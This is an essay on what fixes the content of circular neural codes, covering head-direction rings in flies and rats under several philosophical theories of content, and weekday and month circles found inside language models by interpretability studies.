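In an experiment by Mussells Pires and colleagues, flies used the wind to set a goal direction and the bar to maintain it. The team blew air at walking flies for 30 seconds from a fixed direction relative to the bar, and the flies turned to face the wind. The team then switched off the air and made the bar jump by 180 degrees. The flies typically turned until the bar was back where it had been when they were facing the wind, and some did this for all six wind directions tested. When the team silenced the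 compass neurons, flies still turned into the wind while it was blowing but did not return to that direction afterwards.

An animal whose goal is set by the wind could respond to a moved landmark in the same way as one with a stored goal. Suppose a steady wind from 200 degrees continuously holds the goal at ring position 240, while the card sets the offset of the bump. If we turn the card by 90 degrees, the animal settles at 290, just as it did with a stored goal. But its goal is now to face the wind, so 290 is wrong and the angle to the card is irrelevant. To distinguish the two cases, we can leave the card alone and turn the wind by 30 degrees. Only an animal whose goal follows the wind will then turn by 30 degrees.

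An experimenter therefore has to find out what anchors both the goal and the heading. If turning the card shifts the animal's course by the same angle, and turning the other cues does not, we have good reason to describe both positions relative to the card. In the worked example, position 240 then corresponds to the direction 200 degrees clockwise from the card, wherever the card is in the room.

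## What theories of content say about the zero point

Experiments can show that a bump position correlates with a particular angle from the card, but this does not settle whether the position represents that angle. Fire correlates with smoke, yet few people would say that fire represents smoke. A theory of content explains what makes a state represent one thing rather than another. Philosophers have proposed several, and they disagree even about a simple cue rotation.

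### One test case and four candidate contents

Suppose the card hangs on the north wall, headings run clockwise from north, and the offset is 40 degrees. The bump is at 100 when the rat faces 60. The experimenter takes the rat out, moves the card 90 degrees clockwise to the east wall, and puts the rat back. The ring follows the card, so the bump is now at 100 when the rat faces 150. Whether the rat misrepresents its heading depends on what position 100 represents:

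1. A compass bearing, or some other direction fixed to the ground. The content is "facing 60 degrees clockwise of north", and the rat is wrong by 90 degrees.
2. An angle from the card. The content is "facing 60 degrees clockwise of the card". The card is now at 90 and the rat faces 150, so the rat is right.
3. A direction in this enclosure as currently anchored. The content is "facing the direction that went with this position when the ring last settled on its surroundings". The ring settled afresh when the rat came back, so the rat is right.
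4. No single direction, only differences between headings. Position 100 has no content alone, but two positions 90 degrees apart represent headings 90 degrees apart. The rat has made no mistake.

The card angle and the anchored direction differ if the card moves while the rat is inside and the ring keeps its old offset. A rat facing 60 then has its bump at 100, although it is facing 30 degrees anticlockwise of the card. The rat is wrong by 90 degrees if the content is the card angle, but right if the content is the anchored direction. If the bump slips by 30 degrees in the dark, the rat is wrong on all four candidates. Even if only differences have content, it is wrong about how far it has turned since the light went out.

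Philosophers have mostly developed their theories with other examples, such as frogs, honeybees, thermostats and the rat's place cells. What they would say about the turned card has to be inferred from what they say about those examples.

### Structural correspondence on its own

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie base representation on resemblance. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020), in *Structural and indicator representations*, explain the view with a thermostat. A strip made of two metals bends as the room warms, and the pattern of its bending mirrors the pattern of temperatures. The view is attractive because the strip's shape is inside the thermostat and can help to switch the furnace on, whereas a mere correlation with temperature does not seem able to cause anything.

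In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) retells a similar example from Robert Cummins. A toy car cannot sense the walls of its track. As the car moves, its wheels draw a card through it, and a pin running along a slit in the card steers the car. If the slit has the same bends as the track, the car gets through without touching the walls.

On a theory of this kind, turning the white card changes nothing relevant. The ring corresponds to the headings equally well with an offset of 40, −50 or any other value. One could conclude that only differences between positions have content. Alternatively, one could accept that a structure represents everything it resembles, a view Nirshberg and Shapiro attribute to Cummins. Position 100 would then represent 60, 150 and every other heading, so it could never misrepresent the heading.

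The toy car's starting place plays the same role as the ring's offset. As Shea points out, the car does not detect where it is, so somebody has to start it at the place on the track that matches the pin's place in the slit. If the car starts a metre too far along, it makes every turn a metre too late, even though the slit still has exactly the shape of the track.

The main objection is that content this loose explains nothing. A map of Madison may also fit another town, and the strip's bending may mirror pressure as well as temperature, so resemblance cannot explain why the thermostat regulates temperature. O'Brien replies that a system's behavioral dispositions tie its states to one subject. This would connect the ring with headings, because the animal uses it to steer. It would connect position 100 with one heading only if the rat did something specific when the ring was at that position,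 such as setting off for its nest. We would still have to know whether the rat's success depends on the nest's direction relative to north or to the card. Nirshberg and Shapiro conclude that, once the reply appeals to dispositions, use explains much of what resemblance was supposed to explain.

### Covariation

Other theories start from the conditions that regularly accompany a state. In Fred Dretske's version, a state indicates a condition if the probability of the condition, given the state, is 1. He later allowed somewhat lower probabilities.

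Suppose a rat has eight sessions with the card on the north wall and two with it on the east wall. The ring always follows the card, and the bump spends the same time at 100 in every session. Whenever the bump is at 100, the rat is facing 60 degrees clockwise of the card, but this is 60 degrees clockwise of north only when the card is on the north wall. Given a bump at 100, the probability is therefore 1 for the card angle and 0.8 for the north angle. Covariation therefore supports reading the bump as the card angle, and on that reading the rat in the test case makes no mistake.

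The answer depends on which occasions we count. If the card had never moved before the test, both probabilities would have been 1, and covariation could not have distinguished the card angle from the compass bearing. Now suppose we count the rat's whole life, which it divides equally between four enclosures where its offsets are 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Over all four, position 100 goes with any one compass bearing only a quarter of the time. The probability is no higher for the card angle, because most places a rat visits contain no white card. But within each enclosure, position 100 goes with a single bearing with probability close to 1, which favours the anchored direction.

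A well-known objection is that covariation leaves no room for error. A cell in a frog's eye fires at flies and makes the frog snap, but it also fires at small pellets. If the cell represents whatever it covaries with, its content is "fly or pellet", and a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. By the same reasoning, if position 100 on the ring occurs at a heading of 60 degrees in the light but at anything from 30 to 90 degrees after time in the dark, its content would be "somewhere between 30 and 90 degrees", and a slip of 30 degrees would not count as an error.

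Dretske replied that content also depends on function. Natural selection connected the frog's cell to its tongue because the cell indicated flies, so the cell represents flies even when a pellet sets it off. To apply this reply to the ring, we need to know what the ring is for.

### Function and the honeybee's dance

Ruth Millikan's theory, a form of teleosemantics, explains content in terms of function. One part of a system produces signals and another part, the consumer, acts on them. A signal's content is the condition that explains why acting on such signals helped ancestors to survive and reproduce. For example, a honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of its dance from the vertical matches the angle between the sun and the nectar. Bees that watched the dance and flew off at that angle to the sun found food when there was nectar in that direction. The dance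 therefore represents nectar in that direction, and is false if there is none.

Millikan also requires a mapping in which turning the dance by ten degrees corresponds to turning the direction of the nectar by ten degrees. She sometimes presents this mapping as the basic relation of representing, with function needed only to explain error. But Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that function alone fixes content in her theory.

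Shea's argument uses the number of waggles in a bee's dance, which signals how far other bees should fly. In a simplified version, one to five waggles stand for 300, 150, 100, 75 and 60 metres, so the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. Shea then scrambles the list to 75, 300, 60, 150 and 100 metres. If the watching bees had flown these distances, and the dancers had produced the matching dances reliably enough, the bees would have found nectar just as well, and the scrambled list would have given the contents. Some mapping exists in either case, so its existence cannot explain why three waggles represent 100 metres. How the watching bees react and what made their reactions successful explain this, because they pick out one mapping from the many. Shea regards this as a clarification of Millikan's theory rather than a refutation.

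We can apply the argument to a zero point by rotating the dances instead of scrambling them. If every dancer added 90 degrees to its dance and every watcher subtracted 90, the colony would eat as well as before. A vertical dance stands for the sun's direction only because dancers and watchers use it that way. The dance also gives an angle from the sun, which moves, so a dance at 40 degrees from the vertical represents one compass bearing in the morning and another in the afternoon. Similarly, a position whose content is an angle from the card represents a new bearing when the card moves.

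Bees have shared their dance code for many generations, whereas a rat may take up a new offset in each enclosure, so natural selection cannot have favoured this rat's offset of 40. Millikan's theory can account for this. On her theory, a dance at exactly 84 degrees would have a content even if no bee had ever danced at that angle, because selection favoured the general rule. Selection could likewise have favoured a process that ties the rat's ring to each new place and keeps it tied. Position 100 would then have a content even in an enclosure unlike any that the rat's ancestors visited.

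For the turned card, the verdict depends on how those ancestors used their rings. If they stored the direction of a nest and relied on it for weeks, they got home because the landmarks and the nest both stayed where they were. Each position on the ring therefore had to keep to one direction on the ground, and a rat whose ring follows a moved card is wrong by 90 degrees. Like a frog that snaps at a pellet, the rat has a brain that is working normally, but without the circumstances that made this way of working useful. If the ancestors instead stored a new direction on every outing, they needed the offset to stay the same only until they were home. That favours the anchored direction, and the rat in the test case is right.

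We do not know which of these histories is true, or whether both are. A defender of the theory can fairly answer that content depends on history, and that our ignorance is no reason to reject the theory. But without knowing the history, we cannot use the theory to settle the test case.

### Correspondences that a system exploits

In his 2018 theory, Shea gives structure its own role in fixing content and considers learning as well as evolution. He starts from "task functions", which are roughly outcomes that a system achieves from many starting points and that natural selection, learning from rewards or the organism's own survival has helped to establish. For example, one task function of a rat is reaching a place where it has found food.

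A structural correspondence can help to fix content only if the system can exploit it. Later processing must respond systematically to the relation between the internal states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to the system. Travellers can see and use the correspondence between the Survey of India's maps and the country. The pebbles on a London parade ground also correspond to India's towns and rivers under some mapping, but nobody could plan a journey with them. An exploitable correspondence fixes content when it directly explains how the system performs its task functions.

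Shea's main example is the rat's place cells, each of which fires when the rat is in one particular place. When the rat rests, these cells fire in sequences that match routes through its surroundings, and the evidence suggests that rats use the sequences to plan. If a rat picks the shortest route by picking the shortest sequence, then one cell activating another represents that two places are close together. In Shea's account, each cell's correlation with the rat's actual location usually determines which places those are, rather than the sequences.

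The same division applies to head-direction cells. If a later circuit uses the angle between two ring positions, that angle represents the angle between two headings. Which heading position 100 represents depends on a correlation that anchoring maintains.

To decide which correlation matters, Shea proposes a rough test. We ask which one, if it became stronger or weaker, would most affect the system's chance of success. Imagine two rats that steer by their rings:

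- For one rat, food is always 60 degrees clockwise of the card, and the experimenter moves card and food together. If the ring kept to north instead of the card, the rat would go hungry. Position 100 represents the card angle, and the rat in the test case is right.
- For the other rat, food is always at the same spot in the room, 60 degrees clockwise of north. The card nearly always hangs in the north, but on the few days when it does not, the ring follows it and the rat misses the food. Position 100 represents a direction fixed to the ground, and the rat in the test case is wrong by 90 degrees.

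The 1997 maze experiment with the white curtain resembles the first of these. In *Investigating neural representations*, a philosopher's study of navigation research, Bechtel (2014) notes that the rats chose the correct arm only when their head-direction cells had rotated. The usual card experiments give the theory less evidence to use. If pellets can turn up anywhere in the cylinder, a rat finds just as many whichever way its ring is anchored, so its success there cannot show what position 100 represents. To find that out, we would have to look at the rest of the rat's life or at its evolution.

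If the card has never moved, the card angle and the ground direction explain the rat's success equally well. A theory of content may not have to choose between them. Shea accepts a similar result for place cells, whose contents may be indeterminate between absolute locations, locations relative to landmarks and locations relative to one another. He thinks we should expect this in simple systems, which lack the many interacting parts that make human beliefs more specific. On this view, there may be no definite answer to whether a rat misrepresents its heading the first time someone moves its card. There could be one after many sessions in which the food either moved with the card or stayed behind.

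The theory does exclude some contrived contents, such as position 100 representing "60 degrees from north while the card hangs in the north, or 150 while it hangs in the east". Shea argues that a list of alternatives is generally a poor explanation of success. A frog whose ancestors ate three species of fly has a cell that represents flies, not "one of these three species". Similarly, the angle from the card is a better candidate than the list because it covers both positions of the card with one condition.

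### Whether one bump is enough for structure

A map represents distances by having many points on it at once, but a ring has only one bump. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, distinguishes structural representations, in which a relation between parts has a content, from "organized" families, in which similar states represent similar things but only one state is in use at a time. Honeybee dances are an organized family. No bee compares two dances, so the angle between them represents nothing.

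A bump considered alone is in the same category as the dances. This counts against the view that only differences between headings have content, because a circuit that reads one position at a time doesn't use differences. The view has more support where a circuit reads two positions together, as the fly's steering circuit does when it compares the heading with a stored goal.

Even there, it is unclear whether Shea's definition applies. He discusses a neuron that sums the firing rates of two others, and denies that the relation between those rates represents anything. The rates are inputs to the sum, and their relation has no further causal role. The fly's PFL3 cells also combine two inputs, but the turning signal they produce depends on the angle between heading and goal, which is a relation between the two things represented. That is a reason to treat the comparison as structural, at least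 in this circuit.

### Whether structure makes content more definite

Supporters of structural representation often claim that structural representations have more determinate content than indicators. An indicator, such as the frog's cell, represents a condition by reliably occurring with it. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue that the two kinds are equally determinate, because each corresponds to many things and how it is used determines which one it represents.

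Nirshberg and Shapiro also argue that an indicator is just a very coarse structural representation. If a spring stretches by a centimetre for each whole gram hung on it, its lengths mirror weights, though less finely than a smooth spring's would. A spring with steps of two grams mirrors them more coarsely still. Making the steps larger eventually gives a spring that stretches only once, at 100 kilograms, and is in effect a switch. They see no point in this series at which structure disappears. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, also concludes that there is no real distinction between structural representations and detectors.

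Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski disagree. They imagine a thermostat with a strip that takes a different shape at each temperature, but its shape at 33 degrees is more like its shape at 17 than its shape at 34. With suitable wiring, the thermostat could still control the furnace, so its success does not seem to depend on resemblance. Nirshberg and Shapiro answer that resemblance depends on how a system reads its states. For example, a single row of brain cells could store a picture of a square if later processes treated the cells as parts of a grid.

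They are right about the ring's zero point, which its shape leaves open. But structure still helps to fix content. Once we know the handedness and the winding number, tying one position to a direction settles the direction for all the others, whereas unrelated indicators would each need a tie of their own. For example, when Kim and colleagues trained flies on only part of the ring, some took up the new offset for the whole scene. Shea makes a similar point that a new place cell could come to represent a place through its links with other cells, before it had ever fired there.

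Nirshberg and Shapiro could reply that the links and turning signals are part of how the system uses the ring. That seems correct, but the structure is then part of the use that fixes content, so the parity holds for the choice of offset but not for everything that follows from it.

Some philosophers think structure determines much more. Holger Lyre defends structuralism about experience, the view that a state's place in a structure fixes its phenomenal content, or what it is like to be in that state. He rejects inverted qualia, the idea that two people's colour experiences could be swapped while everything else stayed the same.

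A perfectly symmetric ring is a hard case for such a view. Every position has the same relations to the other positions, so they all have the same place in the structure. If place alone fixed content, they would all have the same content, which is hard to believe of states that make an animal turn by different amounts. A structuralist has at least three possible answers:

- Only differences between positions have content, so there is nothing further for a single position to represent.
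- The relevant structure is larger than the ring. It includes the views that excite each position, so position 100 is the one that goes with seeing the card 60 degrees to the left. This helps only if the views are not themselves interchangeable. They are probably not, because an animal's body has a front, and a card straight ahead differs from one behind.
- Real structures of experience are uneven. People's judgements of hues are lopsided enough to distinguish one hue from another, so someone who rejects inverted colours need not have any view about perfect rings.

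The second answer is the most promising for head direction, but it gives up the claim that the ring's own structure is enough to fix content, and it makes the card part of what fixes it. Lyre's view is about experience, and nobody has shown that a bump position is an experience, so the view conflicts with Nirshberg and Shapiro's only if structuralists extend it to representation in general.

### Separating reference from description

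The theories so far are attempts to explain a state's whole content by one relation. Collins argues that a state can be true or false only if it both refers to something and describes it, and he explains reference and description separately. He explains reference by causal history, because reference and causation both pick out a particular thing. He explains description by structure, because a description can apply to many things and a structure can match many systems. He applies this account to macaques that compare the frequencies of two vibrations.

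This is an attractive answer to the problem that structures match too many things, but it is harder to apply to a ring. Headings, unlike vibration frequencies, have no lowest or highest member. If causal history determines that the ring is about the rat's direction from the card, and structure has to supply the description, structure cannot supply "60 degrees", because the ring's structure is the same under every rotation.

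Causal history therefore has to fix the zero point as well as the reference. Under the learning rule of Skaggs and colleagues, it could, because the rat's past views of the card explain why position 100 now goes with one view and not another. That history includes the card, which favours the card angle, but it also includes the light that reached the rat's eyes and the wall on which the card hung. If the wall fixes the content, position 100 represents a direction fixed to the ground, and the rat in the test case is wrong. Anyone who uses causal history this way has to explain why one of these causes matters more than the others.

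### Matching across several channels

Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, ask how a system could respond to the difference between correct and incorrect representation. They require the system to refer to a target, identify some of the target's characteristics and evaluate the information it has. It can evaluate this information by comparing several channels and detecting when they disagree.

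Mamak and Miłkowski take their notion of matching from a mathematical theory of information flow. It applies to two sets of items, each sorted into types. A map pairs types in one set with types in the other, and also pairs individual items. The two sets match if an item has a given type exactly when its partner has the corresponding type. Mamak and Miłkowski also allow partial matches, since real ones are seldom perfect.

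For the ring, we can pair the heading at each moment with the bump's position. The rule "position 100 goes with a heading of 60 degrees" holds only before the card moves, and "position 100 goes with a heading of 150 degrees" holds only afterwards. The rule "position 100 goes with 60 degrees clockwise of the card" holds throughout. Since at least one rule fits at every stage, we still need a reason to prefer one of them.

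Part of the reason is that the rat can detect errors only by comparing cues. If the experimenter disorients the rat and cleans the floor, the card is the only directional cue when the rat returns. Nothing conflicts with it, so the rat cannot detect an error. If the card moves while the rat is inside, the sight of it conflicts with the rat's turning signals, and the rat could in principle detect an error. Mamak and Miłkowski hold that the errors a system can detect must constrain the contents we attribute to it. They even doubt that a frog's bug detector represents anything if the frog never registers a mismatch after swallowing a dummy. By this standard, a rat with no independent access to north does not represent compass bearings. The anchored direction is the best candidate for the content, because the rat's various cues would agree on it.

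The obvious objection is that channels can agree and all be wrong. In a case mentioned in Bechtel's study, experimenters removed the visual cues, and head-direction cells and place cells often rotated by unpredictable amounts, but together. Comparing the two would have revealed no conflict, although both had lost their relation to the room. Mamak and Miłkowski can reply that their account relies on independent channels, and these two are evidently not independent. That is a good reply, but it makes the account's verdict depend on how many independent sources of direction a rat has, which varies between experiments.

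They also answer a more radical objection from Matej Kohár, who argues that a state's internal structure is enough to explain success, without mentioning its similarity to anything. They reply that similarity is a relation between two things and cannot depend on one of them alone. The example of the turned card supports their reply. The ring has the same internal structure before and after the turn, but a rat that steers by it towards food on the north wall succeeds only before the turn.

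The table compares the theories across the four candidates. Its last column gives the authors' own examples, and the other entries apply their theories to the turned card.

| Theory | Compass bearing | Angle from the card | Direction as currently anchored | Only differences | Authors' own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural correspondence alone (Cummins; O'Brien and Opie) | Fits no better than other directions | Fits no better than other directions | Fits no better than other directions | Best supported | Toy car, thermostat |
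| Covariation (Dretske) | If the card never moves | If the card moves and the ring follows | If we count each enclosure separately | Holds for pairs of positions | Frog, thermostat |
| Teleosemantics (Millikan) | If ancestors relied on old stored directions | If ancestors' goals moved with landmarks | If ancestors stored a new direction on each outing | If the consumer uses only differences | Honeybee dance |
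| Exploited correspondence (Shea) | If food stays put when the card moves | If food moves with the card | If the rat learns a new goal after each anchoring | If a circuit compares two positions | Place cells |
| Place in a structure (Lyre) | No | If the structure includes views of the card | If the structure includes the surroundings | If the structure is the ring alone | Experience |
| Reference and description (Collins) | If the relevant cause is the wall | If the relevant cause is the card | If the relevant cause is the whole scene | All that structure can supply | Macaques comparing vibrations |
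| Matching across channels (Mamak and Miłkowski) | No, if the rat cannot check it | If the card is the only cue | Best supported | Matches, but leaves the direction open | Letter recognition, brain imaging |

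## What ties the points of a weekday or month circle to particular tokens

A model's input and output weights link its weekday circle to tokens, much as learned connections link a rat's head-direction ring to the cue card. We still need to know whether the model uses the circle to answer questions about days, what makes a point represent Monday rather than Tuesday, and whether linking that point to the word "Monday" also links it to the day itself.

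### How researchers found the circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found weekday and month circles with a search that did not start from a list of days or months. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a fixed direction in the space of activations. The search had three steps:

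1. The team grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions.
2. For each group, it rebuilt the model's activations from that group's entries alone.
3. It plotted the rebuilt activations along the directions in which they varied most, and looked for shapes.

In GPT-2, an early and small language model, the search found circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, it found circles for days and months. The team identified the GPT-2 circles by eye, but also scored 1,000 groups on how hard they were to split into separate one-dimensional parts. All three circles were among the 28 highest-scoring groups.

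### Moving a point on the circle

A circle in the activations may have no effect on what the model writes, so Engels and colleagues gave three models questions that require counting around the week or the year. For example, a model had to name the day two days from Monday or the month four months from January. Seven starting days and intervals of one to seven days gave 49 weekday prompts, and twelve starting months and intervals of one to twelve months gave 144 month prompts.

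Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would produce, even though it has both circles.

In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the team then replaced the point for one day with the point for another:

1. From the activations at the word that names the day, it kept the five directions with the most variation.
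2. Within these, it found the plane in which the seven days come closest to seven evenly spaced points on a circle.
3. In a prompt about Monday, it moved the activations to another day's point in that plane, such as Thursday's, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts.
4. It let the model finish, and compared the score for the old answer with the score for the answer that would be right for Thursday.

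In the early layers, this changed the scores almost as much as copying all the activations from a prompt about Thursday. The effect dropped off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. The team also tried points inside and outside the circle, and in Mistral 7B the answer depended mainly on the angle.

This is good evidence that the circle can carry information about the day in these models. But the team had averaged out everything else, so the models may normally use other information as well. The results also don't show that an angle identifies a day on its own, because the team had to label each activation with its day to find the plane. A plane from the autoencoder search, which used no labels, worked nearly as well in Mistral 7B, but the team still needed labels to place the days within it.

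### Adding instead of turning the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers to answer questions about weekdays, months and hours. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The paper had tested whether the model instead finds the answer by rotation, which here would mean turning August's point halfway round the month circle. Small networks trained only on arithmetic with remainders do use circles to compute their answers.

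The team first found where the model computes the answer. They trained a procedure to find small sets of directions in the activations that carry the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. At the last token of the prompt, such swaps succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time just before a particular step in layer 18. Just after that step, swapping the starting month mostly failed, but the answer could be swapped.

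If the model turned a circle, we would expect to find one at that step. The team found the month circle at the word that names the month, but at the last token no reliable circle appeared until layers 22 to 25. What the model has at layer 18 is a number, as two experiments show:

- When the team copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. These transfers worked about as often as the model answered month questions correctly on its own.
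- When the team copied the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to write 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both, the expected number appeared in more than 60 per cent of cases.

The second experiment is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the model moves a point around a circle. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, so the point would end in the same place for both, but the transferred numbers were different. The model had often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month.

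The model uses circles for numbers in this addition. The angle repeats every 10 numbers on one circle, and every 2, 5, 20, 50 or 100 on others. Feucht and colleagues found these circles in ordinary sums and then used them to change answers about months. For example, the sum for "four months after March" is 7, so setting the circles to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. This worked well on average, but not for every prompt, and the team had to multiply the change by ten. A set of 28 neurons in layer 18 does most of the adding in that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent.

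The model's mistakes also suggest addition. It correctly answered every month question with a sum of 12 or less, but only 55 per cent of those with a higher sum. January still acts as the start of the year for this model, since on a circle four months after November would be no harder to find than four months after January.

These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who moved the point at the word that names the day or month, before any addition. Moving August's point to October's would change 8 to 10 and make the answer two months later. Turning a circle would give the same result, so the earlier experiments could not distinguish the two methods. Feucht and colleagues studied only one small model and only addition questions, so other models may well work differently.

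### Why text produces circles

If the model does not rotate its month circle, the best explanation for the circle is that it reflects how often words appear near one another. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, point out that in Wikipedia text January appears with February and December more often than with August.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, work out what follows from such a pattern. Let P<sub>ij</sub> be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and let P<sub>i</sub> and P<sub>j</sub> be the probabilities of the two words separately. The score for the pair is

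M<sub>ij</sub> = (P<sub>ij</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>) / ½(P<sub>ij</sub> + P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>)

The score for a pair of words is zero if they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and about 0.67 if they occur together twice as often as that. A word-embedding model, one of the simplest kinds of language model, learns a list of numbers for each word. Training makes the inner product of two words' lists (the sum of the products of matching entries) approximate the score for that pair.

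Suppose the score for two months depends only on the interval between them. The table of scores is then circulant, which means that each row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Four seasons are enough to show what happens. The numbers here are invented:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
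| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Summer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

To find the shape, we look for patterns that the table only stretches or shrinks. One is (1, 0, −1, 0), the cosines of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the spring row gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the other two rows give −0.75 and 0. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.75, so the pattern's weight is 0.75. The sine pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) has the same weight.

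Of the other two patterns, the constant one (1, 1, 1, 1) has a weight of 2.25, but it is the same for every season, and researchers remove it by subtracting the average. The alternating one (1, −1, 1, −1) has a weight of only 0.25. The sine and cosine therefore dominate. With the cosine as the horizontal coordinate and the sine as the vertical one, the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order: winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1).

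Because the sine and cosine have equal weight, any mixture of them has that weight too. For example, their sum, (1, 1, −1, −1), is also multiplied by 0.75. Using this sum and the difference (−1, 1, 1, −1) as the two coordinates rotates the circle by 45 degrees, and reversing the sign of the sine reflects it. Karkada and colleagues prove that the circle can likewise be rotated or reflected for any number of evenly spaced words, so the scores do not fix any month's angle.

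An evenly spaced ring also doesn't determine which name belongs to which point. If we rename winter as spring, spring as summer, summer as autumn and autumn as winter, the table stays the same.

Real data fit this account well. Karkada and colleagues found that the scores for months in English Wikipedia depend mostly on the interval. The theory also predicts the shapes they found in word embeddings and in Gemma 2 2B, a language model, including how the circle bends. In the example, the alternating pattern lifts winter and summer above the plane and lowers spring and autumn below it, which makes a saddle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, saw that Mistral 7B's weekday and month circles are similarly bent when plotted in three dimensions. They also found that a commercial text-embedding model arranges the dates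 of the year in a loop. Distances along this loop have a correlation of 0.97 with distances in the calendar.

May is the only month that lies off the circle in simple word embeddings, because "may" also expresses possibility. The same happens in Gemma 2 2B if the prompt contains only the name of the month. If the prompt makes clear that a month is meant, May moves into its place on the circle over successive layers.

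Prieto and colleagues show that a circle can also save space. They trained a small network to compress and then reconstruct a record of which of 10,000 words occur in a passage. When the network had 1,000 numbers to store each record, the months formed a circle. When it had enough numbers, it gave each month its own direction, and the circle disappeared.

A network can also learn a circle because a task requires one. In a network trained on addition with remainders, a circle formed even though no pair of numbers occurred together more often than any other. Removing the circle's sine and cosine directions reduced accuracy from 100 to 3 per cent. A circle's shape is therefore not enough to tell whether it comes from the text or from a task. The month circle matches how the month names occur together, which is good evidence that it comes from the text. This would also explain why GPT-2 has the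 circles but cannot answer the questions.

### What ties each point to its own word

The input weights are the first thing that ties a point to a token. Because of how the model works, swapping the input weights for Monday and Tuesday would make it process every mention of Monday as it now processes Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found in experiments that changing the resulting point on the circle changes the answer, so later processing depends on that point.

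The output weights turn activations back into tokens. Swapping the output weights for Monday and Tuesday would make the model write Tuesday wherever it would otherwise write Monday. However, these weights act only on the last layer's activations, so their connection to a circle in an earlier layer depends on the layers in between. Feucht and colleagues did not work out how Llama-3.1-8B gets from 14 to February, which is part of that connection.

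Words that appear more often near some months than others provide a third tie. "Ski" is more common near December than near August, and "beach" is more common near August. These words remove the ambiguity in the table of scores. If we moved every month's name one step forward but left "Christmas" alone, "Christmas" would appear near January instead of December, and the scores would change. In the network that Prieto and colleagues trained, "Christmas" and "summer" lined up with the months they accompany.

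Karkada and colleagues tested how much seasonal words contribute to the circle of months. They set the scores between all pairs of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and recalculated the embeddings from a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. A table of just the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the order was lost when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. This is causal evidence, but only for simple word embeddings, because nobody retrained a large language model on the altered counts. Words such as "weekend", which is tied to Saturday and Sunday, probably play a similar role for weekdays, but the experiment covered only months.

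A fourth tie connects the circle to numbers. When Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August, August acts as 8, and the transfers between month questions and sums show that this link affects the answers. The standard numbering of the months also supplies a starting point, January, which a circle doesn't have on its own.

Weekdays have no single standard numbering, and the evidence on how the model links them to numbers is mixed. When Feucht and colleagues copied results from weekday questions into sums, the answers came out as though Monday were 5 rather than 1. The output weights for Tuesday are most similar to those for 16, and the weights for Wednesday to those for 17, which would also fit Monday as 5 if the model used only the last digit. But when the team set the number circles directly, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0.

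Dropping the tens digit partly reconciles the two numberings. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10 and the following Friday is 16, which become 0 and 6. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why Saturday is 0 and do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days. They are more confident that the model uses the same neurons for weekdays as for sums, because switching those neurons off disrupts its answers.

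### From the word to the day

The discussion so far concerns how a point on the circle is tied to a word. How the word "Monday" is tied to an actual day, such as 7 December 2026, is a different question. A thought experiment can separate the two.

Suppose we replace every weekday name in a model's training text with the name of the next day, so that Monday becomes Tuesday and, at the end of the week, Sunday becomes Monday. For simplicity, suppose also that each day has only one name, that each name is a single token, and that no text discusses how the names are spelled. In the altered text, Christmas Day 2026 falls on a Saturday instead of a Friday, and most offices close on Sunday and Monday instead of Saturday and Sunday.

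We now train one model on the original text and another on the renamed text. Both start from the same random weights, except that we also move the starting weights for the day names one step. Write s(t) for the new name of token t, so that s(Monday) is Tuesday, and s(t) = t for every token that isn't a weekday. Let E be the input weights and U the output weights of the first model, and let E′ and U′ be those of the second. At the start of training,

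E′(s(t)) = E(t) and U′(s(t)) = U(t)

and all other weights are equal. If the two models see their texts in the same order, every step of training performs the same calculation under different names, so the equations still hold at the end. The second model gives each renamed sentence exactly the probability that the first gives the original. Their weekday circles are identical, but the point that belongs to "Monday" in the first model belongs to "Tuesday" in the second.

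The two models get the same total score on the 49 weekday prompts, because moving every day name forward by one turns each prompt into another from the same set, with its correct answer. For example, "two days from Monday" becomes "two days from Tuesday", and the answer changes from Wednesday to Thursday. A perfect score would show that a model has the names in the right order, but it would not show which day each name stands for.

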